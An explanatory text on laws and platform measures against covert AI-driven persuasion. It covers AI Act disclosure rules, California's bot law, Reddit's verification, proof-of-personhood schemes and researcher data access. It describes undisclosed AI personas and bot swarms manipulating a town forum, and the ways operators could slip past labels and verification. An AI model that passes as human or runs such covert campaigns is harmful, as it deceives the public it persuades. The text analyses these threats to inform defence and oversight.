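Since August 2026, EU law has required AI systems that talk to people to identify themselves as AI. It also requires the largest platforms to share data with independent researchers. Reddit now asks suspicious accounts to show that a person is behind them. The disclosure rules can be enforced only once someone has identified the operator, which is usually the hardest part.

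| Rule | Applies from | Whom it binds | What an investigator must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1): AI that interacts with people must identify itself | 2 August 2026 | Providers, who build the system or have it built | Software conducted the exchange without disclosure |
| AI Act, Article 50(4): AI text on public matters needs a label | 2 August 2026 | Deployers, who use the system professionally | AI wrote the published text and no exception applies |
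| AI Act, Article 5: ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Providers and deployers | A manipulative or deceptive technique, a distorted decision, and actual or likely significant harm |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40: data for researchers | 2023 for public data, October 2025 for non-public data | Platforms and search engines with over 45 million EU users | The platform refused or delayed a valid request |
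| California's bot law | 1 July 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot to mislead people in California | Intent to deceive in order to make a sale or influence an election |

### Disclosure under the AI Act

Article 50(1) covers any AI system meant to interact directly with people, unless it is obviously an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks as an example. They add that an AI agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for, and that a system must disclose its nature when asked. An account that complied would reveal two of the four things that covert persuasion can hide. If eight accounts named the developer who wants the swimming pool's land, readers would also learn that they had the same operator. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice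 can settle what the Act means.

A company that supplies only the underlying language model has no direct duty under Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The developer who connects the model to forum accounts must build in the disclosure, so compliance depends on the same person who wants to hide the operation.

If the developer's employee copies the model's text into the forum by hand, Article 50(1) no longer applies, because a person has passed the text on, but Article 50(4) might. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces its current wording, which covers text published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The Commission counts local matters and public services as matters of public interest, so posts about the pool should qualify. The developer could omit the label if someone with relevant knowledge had checked the substance of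 the text and a person or organisation held editorial responsibility. But the guidelines expect the responsible party's identity and contact details to be public, so the operation would no longer be concealed.

Much of what happens in a community falls outside both duties. Neither covers Marta, who posts AI-written replies under her own name, because she uses AI in a personal capacity and pastes the text herself. Posting in a small, closed group chat does not count as publication, so only an AI that converses there by itself needs to be disclosed. Votes are a harder case. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act*, written before the duties applied, warns that people could mistake synthetic likes for genuine opinion. It finds the law unclear but argues that agents' actions probably need labels. The Commission's guidelines accept that an action can be a form of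 interaction, but they require a two-way exchange, and an upvote is hardly a two-way exchange.

The Act also excludes AI systems developed and used only for scientific research. Under the guidelines, for example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation do not have to disclose the AI. A repeat of the Zurich experiment might therefore comply with Article 50, although research ethics, data protection law and the forum's own rules would still apply.

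The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover and assigns most enforcement to national authorities. To impose a fine, an authority must show that an AI wrote the posts or ran the account. A missing label does not prove this, because posts written by people don't need one, and text detectors are too unreliable on short comments. An AI company's records or the operator's software would be much better evidence. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to generated text, but these watermarks do not always survive. For systems that were on the market before August 2026, the marking requirement applies from 2 December that year.

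A fine could deter a company like LKM, which is based in France and has clients to lose. It is unlikely to deter an Iranian agency that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. The Act covers foreign operators who direct their output at people in the EU, and it does not exempt free models, but an authority cannot collect a fine from an operator it cannot identify or reach. Article 50 also does not bind platforms that merely host the posts. Even when a post is labelled, the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that it may persuade readers just as well.

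### Manipulation, sales and elections

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulation even when the system discloses that it is an AI. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the technique also leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

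The invented lifeguard is plainly deceptive, but a regulator would struggle to prove that the ban's other conditions are met. It would need evidence that residents decided differently because of him, which none of the investigations of real operations described earlier produced. It would also have to argue that losing a swimming pool is significant harm. The ban is much better suited to an AI that persuades people to hand over their savings.

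California's bot law (Business and Professions Code, sections 17940 to 17943) has a narrower purpose. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only if the person using it also means to deceive them about the content of the message in order to make a sale or influence a vote in an election. If the pool were in California, a referendum on its sale would probably count as an election, but a council vote would not. A bot that posted the council's true accounts might be lawful in either case.

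The law applies only to accounts where all or substantially all of the posts or actions are not the work of a person. An operator could argue that it does not cover an account if an employee approves each draft. Proof of intent would normally have to come from internal messages or the bot's instructions, and the law does not require platforms to look for either. Utah passed a disclosure law in 2024 and Maine did so in 2025, but these laws concern businesses that use AI to deal with consumers and would rarely cover a political persona.

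### What Reddit and other platforms require

Platforms set their own conditions for having an account, so they do not have to prove intent or harm. Reddit announced new rules in March 2026 with the words "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", quoted in PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Permitted automated accounts now carry an "App" label on their profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit labels the automated accounts it has identified, asks developers to register the rest, and encourages people to keep automated and personal accounts separate.

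Reddit checks only some accounts. Jacobs reports in *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification* that signs such as unusually rapid posting trigger a request to confirm that a person is behind the account, and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Accepted methods include passkeys (login keys stored on a phone or security device), Face ID, and World ID, which relies on iris scans. Some countries' laws may also require government identity documents. Reddit says that no system it uses will reveal a member's real name to Reddit, or their username to the company doing the check.

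A passkey or a face scan on a phone shows that somebody controls the device, but the same person could approve a dozen other accounts. The Zurich researchers could have passed such a check for each of their 13 surviving accounts, because a researcher was already reviewing the comments. Reddit allows real people to post AI-written text and leaves stricter rules to each community. Reddit removes around 100,000 accounts a day, but that figure does not measure how many planted accounts remain.

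X has similar tags for helpful bots. TikTok labels AI-generated videos, and reported labelling 75.7 million in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that nobody outside the company can tell whether that was all the synthetic video on the platform. TikTok would have missed about a quarter if the true total was 100 million, and about nine tenths if it was 750 million. Smaller companies may not manage even this much. Jacobs reports that Digg, a rival to Reddit, shut down its app weeks before Reddit's announcement because it could not control a surge of bots.

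### Proof of one account per person

To stop one operator from running many accounts, a forum needs to verify that each account belongs to a different person. Cryptography can provide this proof of personhood without revealing anyone's name.

1. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, for example by examining a passport or scanning an iris.
2. The applicant's phone creates a long secret number, s. It sends the issuer a scrambled version, which the issuer adds to a public list.
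3. To join the town forum, the phone combines s with the forum's name and computes a code, H(s, forum). H is a hash function, which always gives the same code for the same input but cannot practically be reversed to recover s.
4. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the forum that the code comes from a secret on the list without revealing which one.
5. The forum accepts the code if no existing account has used it.

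A resident who tries to open a second account produces the same code, so the forum rejects the second account. Her code on another site is different, so the two sites cannot match her accounts by comparing codes. The forum can accept three numbered codes from each person to let members keep a separate account for discussing an illness, but an operator would then also get three accounts for every credential.

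Proof of personhood offers more protection against huge networks than against a small campaign in one town. On a forum that allows one account per person, an operator running twenty personas would need credentials from twenty people, and might pay for them. If people rented theirs out for £50 each, twenty would cost £1,000, while credentials for the 10,000 accounts that IntelEye says it bought would cost £500,000.

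The check establishes only that a person obtained the credential, not who writes the posts or pays for them. It would not stop Marta from posting AI text, or the eight residents from hiding their shared brief. Someone could also open an account honestly and then let an AI run it.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that millions of people online lack identification, that biometric checks create privacy risks and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They still consider stronger identity signals among the most promising defences, because these make mass manipulation more expensive. They suggest verified but anonymous posting, with periodic rechecks, since real-name rules would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. The scheme above protects such people better than a real-name rule would, but police who extracted the secret from a seized phone could recompute the owner's code for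 every site and find all their accounts.

Verification can exclude more genuine members than planted accounts. Suppose that 4% of the forum's 9,900 genuine members cannot or will not complete the check. Checking everyone would exclude about 396 of them to remove at most 100 planted accounts. If the forum checked only the accounts flagged by the detector in the earlier example, which has a 5% false positive rate, it would check 495 genuine members and exclude about 20, but miss 10 planted accounts. Reddit's selective approach looks better on these figures, unless the detector mostly flags people on one side of a dispute.

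### The defences proposed in Science

Schroeder and colleagues' Science article proposes an "AI Influence Observatory", which could bring together evidence that platforms and AI companies hold separately. Academic groups, non-governmental organisations and international bodies would agree on standards of evidence, give vetted researchers secure places to analyse data, and use information from journalists and whistleblowers. An impartial international body could investigate severe cross-border incidents and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use to support penalties. If it had platform records, it could settle disputes such as whether IntelEye's agents opened their own accounts.

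The article includes no budget for the observatory, and funding is a serious obstacle. Menczer, who co-wrote it, writes in Salon that the US government has dismantled federal programmes against such campaigns and cut funding for research on them. The observatory would also depend on data from companies whose failures it might expose, and people it accused could dismiss it as political.

Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to run coordination detectors continuously and open them to public audit. The detectors would examine how accounts behave, so nobody would have to judge whether a post was true. But activists also coordinate, and false alarms in the TeleTwin tests fell much more heavily on some political groups than on others. Schroeder and colleagues accept that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively, but they still want platforms to be compelled,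 because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring platforms revenue. Platforms that refused could lose access to advertising markets or app stores.

Optional "AI shields" could let users decide whether to label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm, but the shields need a reliable detector. With the detector in the example above, most of the labelled accounts would belong to genuine members, and swarm operators could add to the errors by falsely reporting their opponents.

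Schroeder and colleagues propose letting openly labelled AI agents post corrections and warnings once investigators have verified a campaign, though they call this perhaps their most perilous proposal. A government could use such agents against its critics, so the proposal includes independent oversight and published criteria. Too many of these agents could also drown out the people they were supposed to protect.

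Measures that make manipulation less profitable pose less danger to legitimate speech. The article suggests denying revenue to content spread by swarms, discounting fake engagement in rankings, publishing audited figures on bot traffic and disrupting the companies that sell manipulation. These steps could hurt commercial services, but not a state agency or a property developer who profits from the land.

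### Researchers' access to platform data

Independent checks on any of these defences need data that researchers have largely lost access to. Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Menczer's group found the fox8 network shortly before it lost free access to Twitter data, and its test on random live accounts would have been much harder afterwards.

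Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act was supposed to restore access to public posts. It gives researchers a right to this data if they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and are studying systemic risks in the EU. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, explain that X offered researchers only what anyone could buy for $5,000 a month or more. The European Commission found that X accepted 4.7% of requests, and in December 2025 fined it €120 million for this and other breaches. Republicans in the US House of Representatives called the decision censorship. That charge is weak on data access, because the data was already visible on X and the right to study it includes no right to remove anything.

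Researchers have also sued for access to data. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes a February 2026 ruling in Berlin that ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International free access for a study of the Hungarian elections. The court confirmed that researchers can sue in the country where they are based. The organisation had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue, so the right is most useful to groups that can find a lawyer within weeks.

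The Commission regards a wait of more than two months as undue delay, according to *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German site Netzpolitik. Qualifying researchers may also collect public posts automatically without asking the platform first. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's promise of free access to generous volumes of data. In *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, Samuel (2026) doubts that this will last because a court case over X's obligations is still pending. A tracker of applications to X had recorded no researcher receiving direct access.

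Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply to national regulators for non-public data under Article 40(4). The Weizenbaum Institute gives personalised recommendation histories and internal documents as examples of such data. The recommendation histories could help show who saw planted posts, but no study described here has used this application process.

These rights apply only to the largest services, about 25 so far (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). The town forum is far too small to be covered. Bruns notes that the list now includes ChatGPT, classed as a search engine. Researchers might therefore be able to request some data from OpenAI, but it is unclear whether they could see an operator's private instructions.

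Even a cooperative platform may supply incomplete data. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites studies in which research interfaces left out about half of the content shown in Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's For You feed. Around a fifth of posts became inaccessible within weeks. Meta and TikTok also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that the platforms later remove. This rule especially harms research on covert persuasion, because the removed posts include those from planted accounts the platforms have caught.

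Menczer writes that researchers no longer have the data to detect and monitor these campaigns. That may be too pessimistic for public posts on X if the July agreement holds. But outsiders still have no reliable way to estimate how many accounts on a large platform are planted, follow one operation across several platforms, or find out who saw its posts. Stravato Emes points out that even with better logs, researchers would not know what readers came to believe.
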